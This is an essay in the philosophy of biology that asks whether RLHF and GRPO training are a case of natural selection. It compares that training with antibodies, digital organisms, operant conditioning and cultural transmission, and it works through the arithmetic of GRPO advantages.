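A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold, 1,064 °C, can rely on it for every other sample, so philosophers would call gold a natural kind. They would not call jade one, because jewellers use the name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite is about a tenth denser, and measurements of one piece of jade are a poor guide to the next unless both are the same mineral.

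One test of whether two processes are the same is whether results about one carry over to the other. In 1927 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population, because bad luck can easily eliminate it while few individuals carry it. Biologists apply this reasoning to both beetles and bacteria, with adjustments for how each reproduces. If RLHF were the same kind of process, results like Haldane's should carry over to it with similar adjustments. Some might carry over and others not, so the test is better applied to one result at a time.

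### Whether natural selection is a mechanism

Comparing causal organisation requires a description of how natural selection is causally organised, and philosophers disagree about whether it has a single causal organisation. Many of them think sciences such as biology explain things by finding mechanisms. On the best-known definition, from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver in 2000, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Gene expression clearly fits this definition, because a cell always transcribes DNA into RNA before translating the RNA into protein.

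Skipper and Millstein (2004), in *Thinking About Evolutionary Mechanisms*, argued that natural selection fits neither this definition nor a rival one from Stuart Glennan that is based on interacting parts. They doubted that natural selection has the required organisation, continuity between stages, and regularity. In the finch example, the birds and seeds on an island have no fixed arrangement, no single activity leads from each stage to the next, and the same drought could turn out differently by chance. Skipper and Millstein still thought that philosophers of mechanism could accommodate natural selection.

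Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that natural selection is a mechanism with two levels, and that a mechanism can work by probabilities. His example was a population of shore snails, some with tall, pointed shells and some with flatter ones. Crabs prey more successfully on the tall-shelled snails. At the level of individuals, the shape of a snail's shell affects its chance of surviving a crab's attack. At the level of the population, many such attacks make flatter shells more common.

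Barros then described the population level in general terms, without the snails and crabs. Havstad (2011), in *Problems for Natural Selection as a Mechanism*, did the same for the individual level and found the result too general, because it also fitted a sieve that keeps the larger particles and a person picking the black marbles out of a bowl. Biologists can identify DNA by its chemistry, whatever it is doing, but snails, moths and bacteria have nothing in common as "selected entities" except that something selects them. Havstad compares natural selection to respiration, which has one mechanism in mammals (lungs), another in fish (gills) and another in insects (spiracles), but no general mechanism.

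If Barros is right, one can compare RLHF with the general mechanism part by part, but a sieve would pass the same comparison. If Havstad is right, finches and bacteria do not share a mechanism in the strict sense, although both are undisputed cases of natural selection. We then could not exclude RLHF for lacking a common mechanism, because that standard would exclude most of biology too.

A description of causal organisation can be less strict than Machamer, Darden and Craver's and stricter than Barros's. Havstad points out that Darden and Cain's description of natural selection is more specific than Barros's because it includes reproduction. This addition excludes the marbles, because picking marbles out of a bowl doesn't produce new ones. The description still doesn't require lungs, shells or any other particular part.

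### Whether natural selection is a cause

Some philosophers deny that natural selection causes anything. Matthen and Ariew (2002), in *Two Ways of Thinking about Fitness and Natural Selection*, describe an investor who puts $100 into each of two funds, one growing at 6% a year and the other at 2%. The investment as a whole grows at 4% at first. After 40 years, the funds hold about $1,029 and $221, and the whole grows at 5.3%. The overall rate rises because the faster fund makes up more of the total, while each fund's own rate stays the same.

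The average growth rate rises by 0.038 percentage points in the first year but by only 0.022 in the forty-first, because by then most of the money is in one fund. In general, the average growth rate rises in proportion to the variance in growth rates, a rule Matthen and Ariew call Li's theorem. It holds whatever makes the parts grow. They take it as the core of natural selection, which they regard as the sum of many births and deaths, not a further influence on them. They accept that natural selection occurs in antibodies, learning and the economy.

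Walsh, Lewens and Ariew (2002), in *The Trials of Life*, likewise deny that selection is a force, and they say the same of drift, which is chance change in a population. Walsh, Ariew and Matthen (2017), in *Four Pillars of Statisticalism*, compare selection to a drop of dye spreading through water. If 1,000 dye molecules are on one side of an imaginary line and 100 are on the other, and half of each group happen to cross, 500 go one way and 50 go the other. The dye therefore spreads although nothing pushes it in that direction.

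Roberta Millstein and others hold that selection is a causal process in the population. On this view, an animal that walks off a cliff because it sees badly contributes to selection, whereas one that dies in a lightning strike contributes to drift. Millstein also argues that selection can produce population-level change even though it does not fit accounts of mechanism that break a whole into parts. Reisman and Forber base a further argument on experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers can change what happens to a population by manipulating selection, and we normally count something as a cause if changing it changes the result. The two sides disagree about the level at which the causes are found, but both accept that causes act on individual animals (Deulofeu 2023).

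On the statistical view, RLHF counts as selection if it contains types whose shares change because they grow at different rates. This standard is easy enough that a savings plan can meet it, and meeting it implies nothing about causes. Walsh and colleagues distinguish this kind of selection from what they call Darwinian selection, in which individuals survive and reproduce according to their ability to cope with their environment. RLHF could involve selection in the statistical sense without involving Darwinian selection.

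On the stricter causal view, a trait that spreads only because it accompanies a useful one has not itself been favoured. If RLHF made long answers more common only because they tended to be more accurate, and the reward model responded only to accuracy, then selection would have favoured accuracy and not length. To call the training selection for a trait, one would have to show that the trait itself raised the reward.

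Walsh and colleagues also claim that whether a population is under selection depends on the model one chooses, which would affect the verdict on RLHF. They imagine ten organisms of type H and ten of type T. In warm years each H has six offspring and each T has four, and in cool years each H has four and each T has six. After six warm years and two cool ones, H outnumbers T by about five to one. This looks like selection, because in each year one type was fitter than the other. It also looks like drift, if warm and cool years are equally likely in the long run and the extra warm years were luck.

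The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the usual equations for predicting the next generation allow only one of these descriptions. A model that gave H and T equal fitness would wrongly predict no average change in any single year. The Price equation allows either description, but it is an identity, and some critics call it empty for that reason. At least part of the apparent freedom to choose a description therefore comes from the choice of equation, so anyone who applies these equations to RLHF should say which ones they are using and for what.

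### Selection as an algorithm

Dennett's claim that natural selection is an algorithm offers another standard that ignores what a process is made of. By his definition, an algorithm's steps must also be simple enough to need no intelligence, and they must guarantee the result. His example was a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers drop out after each round, one person is certain to win ten times in a row, even though nobody has any skill.

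If being the same process means carrying out the same steps, it is still unclear how much of a procedure has to match. Watson (2012) illustrates the difficulty with methods for sorting a list of numbers. Two of them, bubble sort and bitonic sort, use only one operation, comparing two numbers and swapping them if they are in the wrong order. The standard version of bubble sort needs 523,776 comparisons to sort 1,024 numbers, and bitonic sort needs 28,160. They are different algorithms because they arrange the same operation differently.

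Watson uses the example to question whether natural selection is the whole algorithm of biological evolution, but it applies equally to RLHF. A training method could contain a step that favours high-scoring variants without being natural selection as a whole. Watson also points out that nature has other ways of optimising. The atoms in a piece of hot metal settle into low-energy arrangements as it cools, and programmers have copied this as a search method called simulated annealing. Neither the metal nor the program works by natural selection. (Whether a program that does carry out the right steps is a case of selection or a simulation of it is a separate issue, which Robert Pennock has discussed for digital organisms.)

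The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a more basic objection in *Science and selection* (1994), where he considers the idea that scientific theories evolve by selection. He argues that the power of natural selection depends on the specifics of its domain, and so doubts that there is much point in treating selection in science as one member of a general family.

Inheritance shows why the specifics matter. Genes do not blend, so variation lasts from one generation to the next. If offspring were always a blend of their parents, as many people in Darwin's time believed, random mating would halve the variance each generation. After ten generations, less than 0.1% of it would remain, and selection would have almost nothing to act on unless new variation kept appearing very quickly.

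Matthen and Ariew give a second example, which is presented here in an extreme form. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and a, and only plants with one of each survive. These differences in survival are the same however the plants reproduce, but the results are not. If the plants copied themselves, every seedling in the next generation would be Aa and would live. If they reproduce sexually, a quarter of the seedlings are AA, half are Aa and a quarter are aa, so half of them die in every generation, however long selection continues.

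Matthen and Ariew still see a use for the general idea. They combine Li's theorem with a "substrate specification", a list of facts about inheritance, development and so on, and look for explanations in the most specific combination that applies. Sterelny similarly leaves room for a theory of selection in science if it is sensitive to the peculiarities of science. How much the general part contributes remains in dispute, but the two examples suggest that it contributes little by itself. Even if RLHF were selection, one could not predict how far training would go, or where it would settle, without knowing how the network stores and passes on what has succeeded.

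### The quarrel over generalised Darwinism

Economists have had a similar argument about firms. Geoffrey Hodgson, Thorbjørn Knudsen and Howard Aldrich defend generalised Darwinism, the view that variation, inheritance and selection operate in the economy as well as in nature. They claim that firms and animals share the structure that Darwin's principles describe, rather than merely resembling each other, and that each field has to supply its own details. Ulrich Witt, Georgy Levit and other critics saw only an analogy. They argued that mutations arise independently of what will succeed, but new business practices don't, because people foresee results and change their plans accordingly.

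A related dispute concerns organisational ecology, a research programme that Michael Hannan and colleagues began in the 1970s. They argued that industries change mainly because some firms fail and others replace them, since existing firms find it hard to adapt. Suppose 50 of a city's 100 bakeries knead dough by machine, and ten years later 80 of the city's 100 bakeries do. Thirty bakeries that kneaded by hand may have closed, and former employees of the mechanised ones may have opened 30 new bakeries that also used machines. Or 30 bakers who kneaded by hand may have bought machines. Both histories produce the same figures, but only the first looks like Darwinian selection.

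The philosophers Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz denied that organisational ecology was Darwinian. Its researchers treated a population as the set of all organisations with a certain form, and such a set cannot evolve, because any organisation with a new form falls outside it. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, accepts this criticism and adds that the theory had no account of inheritance, but considers it incomplete rather than non-Darwinian. Hull's distinction between replicators and interactors could complete it, if researchers can specify how knowledge passes from one organisation to another.

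Dollimore's "if" is important. Pigeon breeders show that foresight alone does not rule out selection, so the critics' argument from human planning is not decisive. But saying that an inheritance mechanism could be specified is not sufficient, since with enough ingenuity one can describe almost anything as passing something on. Researchers would have to trace particular practices from older bakeries to newer ones and show that these practices affected which bakeries lasted.

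### How abstract the standard should be

One way to choose a standard is to try it on cases that cause little disagreement. A good standard should count finches in a drought and bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance as the same process, but exclude a sieve. The table compares four cases with the finches, starting with the most abstract standard.

| What a process must share with the finches | Resistant bacteria | Spiegelman's RNA | Two funds | Sieve |
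|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types grow or survive at different rates | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Heritable traits cause differences in reproduction | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| The same, in living organisms | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| The same, in birds with beaks | Different | Different | Different | Different |

By the standard in the top row, RLHF counts as natural selection because its training is designed to make some responses more likely than others. By the standards in the bottom two rows, it does not, because a language model is not a living organism. Only the standard in the second row requires an investigation of RLHF, because it is not obvious what in RLHF reproduces or inherits anything.

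Picking the easy cases in advance may seem circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that counterexamples to definitions of selection assume that we can recognise selection without a definition. That assumption is a serious problem for borderline cases, but much less of one for easy cases such as bacteria and sieves.

The most useful standard for calling RLHF an instance of natural selection is therefore that the two have the same causal organisation, at the level of detail in the second row. A shared equation is not sufficient, but it is worth looking for, because a process without the right pattern of change is unlikely to have the right causes. If RLHF has variants that exist before the environment acts on them, and success amplifies those variants but nothing reproduces, RLHF is better described as a sibling of natural selection. If the two share only an equation, they are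 analogous, even if the equation is exact.

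## Trying the standards on antibodies, learned habits, culture and digital organisms

Researchers have described antibodies, evolving computer programs, learned habits and culture as products of selection, though each lacks something that finches have. An antibody does not breed, a computer program is not alive, a habit exists inside one animal, and a cultural trait such as song can pass between unrelated birds. Few dispute that antibodies are products of selection, but many dispute it for habits and culture.

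### Antibodies

A B cell is a white blood cell that makes antibodies of a single shape. While it develops in the bone marrow, it builds its antibody genes by joining a few pieces of DNA from a larger stock, partly at random. Nearly every new B cell therefore has a different antibody, and a person has many millions of kinds before meeting any particular infection. In 1957 the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that an invader stimulates only the cells whose antibodies already happen to fit it. Those cells divide, and each founds a clone, a family of cells with the same antibody. This clonal selection theory replaced the template theory.

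The first antibodies to respond usually fit loosely. They improve over the following weeks in germinal centres, temporary structures in the lymph nodes and spleen, where B cells go through a repeated cycle:

1. A cell divides, and its antibody genes mutate at a rate of about one letter in a thousand per division, roughly a million times the normal rate.
2. The new cells stop dividing and pick up pieces of the invader with their altered antibodies. A cell whose antibody binds more tightly picks up more.
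3. Each cell presents what it has picked up to helper T cells, which are in short supply. The cells that present the most get the most help.
4. Cells that get too little help die. The rest divide again, and those that got the most help divide the most times.

The parts of the genes that determine an antibody's fit are about 700 letters long, so a dividing cell acquires a little under one mutation there on average. Most of these mutations do nothing or make the fit worse, but a rare improvement can spread quickly. If cells with a better antibody leave 1.5 descendants per cycle for every one the others leave, they can grow from 1% of the population to 37% in ten cycles and 97% in twenty.

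Clonal selection fully meets Godfrey-Smith's minimal definition. B cells vary, each has a parent cell, daughters inherit the parent's antibody genes with small changes, and the differences affect how many descendants a cell leaves. The body directs mutation to the antibody genes, but not towards changes that would improve the antibody's fit to its target. The definition applies to the B cells, which reproduce, and the antibody is one of their traits, as a beak is a trait of a finch.

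The main difference from finches is that the whole process takes place inside one animal and ends when that animal dies. Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001), in *A general account of selection*, describe the organism here as a container. But a short-lived population can still evolve, just as bacteria in a flask do even if somebody later throws the flask away.

### Digital organisms

Avida is a computer system, begun in 1993, in which small programs copy themselves. Each program is a list of instructions that runs on its own simulated processor. Part of the list is a loop that copies the whole list, line by line, and then splits off the copy. The system occasionally writes a wrong instruction into a copy. The new program takes over a nearby space, overwriting whatever was there, so programs that copy themselves faster tend to displace the others.

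In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used Avida to study how complex features evolve. Programs could speed up their processors by performing any of nine logical operations on pairs of numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives a 1 wherever they match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed, and EQU multiplied it by 32. The researchers started 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform none of the operations.

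EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50, where the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations but from the original ancestor by many, and they reused instructions that had served simpler operations. Some of the mutations leading to EQU had been harmful when they first appeared. The researchers could establish all this because Avida keeps a complete record of ancestry, which biologists don't have for eyes or wings.

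Pennock, a philosopher, argues that Avida is an instance of evolution rather than a simulation of it. A spreadsheet that multiplies "number of large-beaked finches" by a survival rate only represents selection, since it contains no finches and nothing in it varies or breeds. The programs in Avida are lists of instructions that actually copy themselves, with errors, and the copies compete for space. They do not stand for bacteria or anything else.

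On the standard of causal organisation, selection requires only that heritable traits cause differences in reproduction. The programs can therefore undergo selection even though their world was built for them, with a copying instruction supplied and rewards that people chose. Spiegelman's RNA also relied on an enzyme that somebody had put in the tube, and people choose which pigeons breed. A stronger objection than the artificial setting is that Avida leaves out a great deal of biology, such as growth and development. That limits what we can learn about finches from an Avida experiment, but it does not prevent the programs from undergoing selection.

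The argument is weaker for an ordinary genetic algorithm, a search method engineers use to design things like antennas. An outer program scores the candidate designs, copies the best, alters the copies and deletes the rest. The method still meets the minimal definition, because each new design takes its contents from particular earlier ones and so has parents. But Zhang and Li's complaint about the swimmer partly applies, since the candidates don't copy themselves. It doesn't apply to Avida, where each program contains its own copying loop, which a mutation can improve or ruin.

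### Skinner's selection by consequences

A hungry pigeon in a box scratches the floor, turns round, flaps and occasionally pecks a button. If pecking the button releases food, the pigeon pecks it more often. This is operant conditioning, learning in which the consequences of an action change how often the animal repeats it. In a 1981 article, "Selection by Consequences", the psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that the same kind of causation shapes species through natural selection, an individual's behaviour through conditioning, and a group's practices through culture. According to Burgos, in *Selection by Consequences, Causality and Essentialism*, Skinner's thesis is that operant conditioning is literally a process of evolution.

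*Without Miracles* quotes a remark that wherever something in biology resembled learning, people first proposed an instructive theory and later replaced it with a selective one. Antibodies and the origin of species both fit this pattern, which seemed to support Skinner. But it does not show that learning itself must be selective, and being taught something is about as clear a case of instruction as there is.

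In *Selection as a Domain-general Evolutionary Process*, Simon and Hessen give a modern defence of Skinner's idea. They say that evolution needs variation, recurrence and selection of traits, and that behaviour can supply all three within one lifetime. They add that a reward selects an action only if it comes soon afterwards and is more likely after the action than without it. If food follows one peck in five but arrives just as often when the pigeon does something else, pecking has no advantage. Selection on beak size likewise stops if finches with large and small beaks survive equally well.

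They support the point with an experiment by Robert Rescorla, who exposed rats to two-minute tones and brief electric shocks. One group received shocks only during the tones, while for the other the chance of a shock was the same whether or not a tone was playing. Tones and shocks coincided equally often in the two groups, but only the first group learned to associate them. (This was classical conditioning, where the animal learns that one event predicts another, and its own actions make no difference.)

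"Recurrence" is a weak requirement in Simon and Hessen's list because things can recur without reproducing. A heartbeat recurs, but it is not the offspring of the one before. They also compare selection to a sieve and illustrate this with beginner's luck. Gamblers who lose at first tend to give up, so those who keep playing are mostly people who won early. This process sorts gamblers without any of them reproducing. If recurrence and sieving are enough, conditioning easily qualifies as selection, but so do many processes that otherwise have little in common with the evolution of organisms.

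*What Darwin Got Wrong*, by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, compares natural selection with Skinner's theory. The book distinguishes a theory's black box, which turns certain inputs into certain outputs, from its account of the mechanism inside. As black boxes, the two theories are very similar. Both take in a varied set of traits or actions and produce a set with more of the successful ones. The same is true of RLHF and Price's flasks, so the comparison has to be between the mechanisms.

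### One account for genes, antibodies and habits

The philosopher Hull, the immunologist Langman and the behaviour analyst Glenn wanted an account of selection that covered genes, antibodies and operant learning without becoming so general that it was empty. The three elements of their account are replication, variation and interaction with an environment. Replication and interaction have to alternate repeatedly, so that interaction determines which changes get passed on.

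Hull and colleagues concluded that all three processes fit, though they differ in other ways. Organisms are the main things that interact with the environment in ordinary evolution, but they only house the immune process. Operant behaviour extends outside the animal, to the button and the food, and its lasting effects are changes in the nervous system. All three are also extremely wasteful, and Hull and colleagues thought this was largely why they can produce new and complex results.

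It is hard to say what replicates when a pigeon learns. The lasting change is in its one nervous system, which does not replicate. Pecks seem the obvious candidate, since they interact with the environment and become more numerous, but they are not what changes and lasts.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article together with replies from other researchers. Godfrey-Smith replied that selection doesn't need faithful copies, only "a systematic correlation between parent and offspring". That makes it easier to count learning as selection, because no two pecks are exactly alike, but it doesn't settle which pecks are the parents. François Tonneau and Michel Sokolowski questioned whether the operant part of the account was coherent. Hull and Glenn later acknowledged that operant learning and culture pose more serious problems than genes and antibodies do.

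### Which kinds of learning could be selection

In *Learning and Selection*, Kingsbury (2008) adopts Hull and colleagues' account of selection but allows less faithful copying. She concludes that operant conditioning "may well be a selection process" but that much other learning is not. The philosopher David Papineau had hoped that learning in general was selection, because beliefs could then have functions as hearts do.

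Kingsbury first separates selection from sorting. When waves grind beach rocks into sand, the harder rocks last longer, so the average hardness of the remaining rocks goes up. But rocks do not have offspring, so no rock is hard because hardness helped its ancestors. Piattelli-Palmarini's theory that infants are born with a stock of possible concepts, and that experience then fixes some of them, may also describe sorting, because nothing in it multiplies.

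Trial and error looks more promising. Kingsbury imagines a gardener who tries two varieties of tomato in untreated soil and drops variety B. Variety A does fairly well, so the gardener tries it in more acid soil and in less acid soil. The more acid soil works better, and adding nutrients to it works better still. The final hypothesis descends from earlier ones by modification, and the failed hypotheses have no descendants. But the final hypothesis has none either, because once it works, the gardener stops modifying it and simply believes it. Like a hard rock, it has survived without reproducing.

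People can learn from others without choosing among rival beliefs. For example, someone can read that Paris is the capital of France without first considering London or Madrid. Such learning is not selection by any definition that requires variants.

### Whether a peck has offspring

Kingsbury proposes three conditions that B must meet to be a copy or descendant of A:

1. The two are alike in at least some respects.
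2. B exists because of A.
3. Some of the likeness depends on A: had A lacked the property in question, B would lack it too.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Last week's food gave Kingsbury the energy to get this week's food, and the two may be alike for that reason, but this week's food is not a descendant of last week's.

A pigeon's pecks clearly meet the first condition. It is harder to say whether they meet the second, because one peck does not directly cause the next. Both come from the state of the pigeon's brain. Kingsbury compares them to two red blood cells from the same bone marrow, which are alike although neither descends from the other. Kingsbury credits Sterelny with the reply that a mother's heart does not directly cause her child's heart either. We still place the two hearts in one lineage, and hearts are a standard example of what selection produces. Kingsbury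 therefore leaves open whether trial-and-error learning is selection until someone defines descent more precisely.

The reply from hearts supports the case for the pigeon less than it seems to. A mother's heart and her child's heart belong to one lineage because the mother reproduced. The brain that produces a pigeon's pecks persists and changes, but it does not reproduce. Pecks are more like the blood cells that bone marrow produces. The important difference is that a peck's success changes the brain that produces later pecks.

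Suppose a pigeon pecks the button twice in its first 100 actions, gets food both times, and pecks six times in the next 100. The first two pecks changed the bird, and the changed bird made all six later pecks, so no fact settles whether the fourth peck came from the first or the second. We therefore can't say that the first two pecks had three offspring each. Someone who thinks pecks have offspring could answer that all six have both earlier pecks as parents, as a chick has two. But by the thousandth peck, each new peck would have hundreds of parents. Resembling them would amount to resembling the average of everything that had worked so far, which is memory in Papale's sense and does not require descent.

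The third condition concerns details, such as whether a pigeon that happens to be turning left when food arrives turns left more afterwards. In 1948 Skinner reported feeding eight hungry pigeons at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six developed a distinct habit, such as turning anticlockwise or swinging the head, and Skinner thought that each bird was repeating what it had been doing when the food came. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer observation and found that nearly all the birds ended up pecking near the place where food appeared as feeding time approached. That habit came more from the food and the nature of pigeons than from accidental details of earlier behaviour.

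Details do carry over when the reward depends on them. If only hard pecks bring food, the pigeon pecks harder. So a reinforced response partly meets the third condition. Its properties become more common, but only if a reward follows and only through a change in the bird. An unrewarded peck doesn't strengthen the habit and may weaken it.

Operant conditioning therefore has variants, an environment that favours some of them, and a memory of what succeeded. It lacks reproduction, unless the brain copies something during this sort of learning, which nobody has yet observed. Chrisantha Fernando and Eörs Szathmáry have proposed that brains may copy patterns of connections or activity, which would supply the missing reproduction. On the standard of causal organisation, operant conditioning is a sibling of natural selection. On Papale's definition it could be an instance, if a bird's successive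 actions count as a population. RLHF is arranged similarly, with the weights in place of the bird's brain, so it starts with the same problem about descent.

### Culture

Culture is a stronger candidate than habits because it passes from one individual to another. Many young songbirds learn their songs from adults. In a dense forest, where trees blur fast trills, a slower song may reach more listeners intact and so be learned more often. The philosopher G. K. D. Crozier used this example in 2010 to defend the idea of cultural selection. The songs vary, a young bird's song comes from particular older songs, and the forest affects which ones spread.

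The best-known objection is that people mostly do not copy. The anthropologist Dan Sperber contrasts two drawings that pass along a chain of people, each of whom sees only the previous person's version. A meaningless scribble soon drifts into something else. A five-pointed star survives because people recognise it and draw a star themselves, usually straightening any crooked arm. The first and last stars are alike, but much of the likeness comes from what each person already knew. For Sperber, B is a true copy of A only if B gets from A the information that makes them similar, so laughter that sets off more laughter is not copied.

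In 2014 Nicolas Claidière, Thom Scott-Phillips and Sperber developed this into an account of how Darwinian culture is. They accepted Darwin's way of explaining large-scale change in populations as the sum of many small events, but regarded selection as a special case that occurs when transmission preserves what is transmitted. In most cultural transmission, people also reconstruct what they receive, and their versions tend towards particular forms, which the three call attractors.

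Attraction can change a whole population without any selection. Suppose a folk tale exists in two versions, one of 300 words and one of 900, and a comfortable length is 500. Each listener retells the tale at a length halfway between what they heard and 500 words. After one retelling the versions are 400 and 700 words long, and after five they are about 494 and 513. Each teller had exactly one listener who retold the tale, so both versions were equally successful and all of the change came from the retelling.

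In 2002, Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to an earlier form of this argument by showing mathematically that cultural evolution can work without accurate copying, and that strong attractors can even make selection easier to see. Suppose the tale can end in a wedding or a funeral, and listeners change any muddled ending to the closer of the two. Retellings are then inaccurate, but a wedding version nearly always produces another wedding version. If wedding versions get 1.2 retellings for every one that funeral versions get, selection between the two endings the attractors allow raises weddings from half of all versions to 86% in ten rounds.

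Both sides are right about different cases. If there is one strong attractor, everyone's version ends up the same whatever they heard, so there is no heritable variation left to select. If there are several, the version a person hears can determine which attractor their own version moves towards, which is inheritance in Godfrey-Smith's sense. So whether a cultural change is natural selection has to be settled case by case.

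### Tracing descent

Several often-cited features do not separate the accepted cases from the disputed ones. Avida is accepted even though it runs on silicon with artificial rewards, and so is a germinal centre, which lies inside a single body and lasts only weeks. Waste and variation without foresight also occur in disputed cases, such as a pigeon in a new box, which tries many things that do not work.

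The accepted cases have traceable descent. Immunologists read the antibody genes of B cells and reconstruct family trees from the mutations the cells share, while Avida records the tree directly. Some culture has traceable descent too. Scholars work out which medieval manuscripts came from which by looking for shared copying mistakes, since two scribes are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake independently. Nobody can draw such a tree for a pigeon's pecks. For stars and folk tales, whether anyone can depends on how much each person reconstructed.

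The mistakes matter as evidence of inheritance because they are useless. A useful property can become common without descent, through a shared reward or a shared attractor. For example, two pigeons in separate boxes may come to peck in the same way, although neither has seen the other, because both boxes reward the same action. A useless quirk that recurs in later items, and only in those that follow from one particular earlier item, is much better evidence that they inherited it.

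## Finding what varies, succeeds and is inherited in RLHF

A population is easier to look for in one training run than in RLHF generally. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a small language model on problems about ranges of whole numbers, each with a single correct answer. The run used verifiable rewards, not a model of human preferences. A program checked each answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. In each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of eight problems. The run produced 19,200 responses, each used once and then discarded, and one trained model.

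The population might be the responses, the weights, or patterns of computation inside the network that compete for influence over what the model writes.

### Responses to a prompt

Suppose the problem is to count the multiples of 3 between 10 and 50. One response lists them and gets 13. Another divides 40 by 3 and rounds up to 14. The responses vary, and success is the reward, which is 1 for the answer 13 and 0 for 14.

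It is harder to identify what is inherited. Training makes the correct response more probable, but the same text will almost certainly never appear again. If a response has 200 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 90%, the probability of the whole text is about one in 1.4 billion. A kind of response, such as one that lists the numbers before counting them, can still become more common.

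All the responses to a problem come from the weights, which change during training, and none comes from another response. The pigeon's pecks likewise come from a single changing source.

Responses do pass on some useless details, the kind of evidence scholars used to trace manuscripts. In the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and Chaudhry used, every token in a response has the same advantage, so if a correct response opens with an odd phrase, the training step makes that phrase more probable along with the counting. But a scribe usually works from one manuscript or a few, whereas the weights after 100 steps of Chaudhry's run combine the effects of 6,400 responses. A later response that opens with the odd phrase may get it from one early response and the rest of its text from thousands of others.

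The responses probably do not form a Darwinian population under Godfrey-Smith's definition, because none of them is a parent in any useful sense. They do under Papale's definition, because the weights serve as the memory and sampling renews the population.

### What the advantage has in common with fitness

Responses have no offspring to count, but each has an advantage, which looks a good deal like fitness. Chaudhry's algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Unlike PPO, which estimates the average reward, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and takes their actual average:

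advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25. The reward for each correct response is 0.75 above the average, and the reward for each wrong one is 0.25 below. The average squared distance from the average is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The correct responses therefore have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the wrong ones −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

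This calculation divides by the group size, eight, as the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some statisticians would divide by seven instead, which gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, points out that the estimate depends on this convention, the group size and how much the rewards vary.

| Correct responses out of eight | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
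|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Biologists calculate relative fitness by dividing an individual's number of offspring by the population's average. If every correct response had one offspring and every wrong response had none, the average would be 0.25. Correct responses would then have a relative fitness of 4 and wrong ones 0, which are 3 above and 1 below the average relative fitness of 1. The advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 are in the same three-to-one proportion. Both measures compare a response with the rest of its group, so a correct response scores higher when correct responses are rare.

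Selection also stops when all members of a population do equally well, just as GRPO does when all responses in a group get the same reward. Before training, Chaudhry sampled eight responses to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty. For 27 of the problems, the eight responses were all correct or all wrong, so such a group would have contributed nothing.

Reward also differs from fitness in having no natural zero, which for fitness means having no offspring. If the rewards were 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the advantages would still be +1.73 and −0.58. If 11 and 10 were numbers of offspring, the relative fitnesses would be only 1.07 and 0.98.

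GRPO also divides each reward's distance from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. As a result, two responses that score 2.01 among six that score 2.00 have nearly the same advantage as two correct responses among six wrong ones. In natural selection, a finch whose beak gave it such a small advantage would barely out-breed the others. Lambert describes a related bias: the division gives more weight to prompts where nearly all responses are right or nearly all are wrong. It triples the distances from the average when one response in eight is correct, but only doubles them when four are.

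The most important difference is that fitness is a count of what happened, such as a finch's three surviving chicks, whereas an advantage is an input to a calculation. An advantage of +1.73 determines how strongly a training step pushes the model towards a response, but how much more common similar responses become depends on the step size and the rest of the network. Failure also has a different effect, because a finch that starves before breeding leaves no offspring, while training uses the text of a wrong response to make similar responses less probable.

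### The weights

An RLHF run has only one set of weights at any moment. Each step slightly modifies the weights left by the previous step, so the successive versions form a line of descent. But every version has exactly one successor, so although the weights may change a great deal over the run, they don't change because some versions leave more successors than others.

Developers often train several models and keep the best, as Chaudhry did when tuning a rival method. They are choosing among whole models, which doesn't happen within a single training run.

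Some people think a single set of weights is enough. Nielson and Elton (2021) argue in *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* that most AI algorithms, including gradient descent, work by variation and selection. Their account requires neither replication nor inheritance, and it allows variation to follow a rule of thumb about where to look. In their example, borrowed from Campbell, a single-celled paramecium runs into an obstacle, tries one direction after another and keeps going in the first that is free. Gradient descent likewise measures the error, moves to what should be a better set of weights and repeats.

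Nielson and Elton name some exceptions, and one shows how easily gradient descent meets their definition. Suppose we want the line through the origin that best fits two points, (1, 2) and (2, 4). A formula gives its slope as (1×2 + 2×4) / (1² + 2²) = 2. Gradient descent from a slope of 0, with a step size of 0.1, gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. They count the gradual method as evolutionary and the formula as an exception. Yet the gradual method calculates its direction from the same data as the formula and just takes longer to arrive. It goes to 1 without trying −1 or any other slope in its place, whereas the paramecium does try directions that fail.

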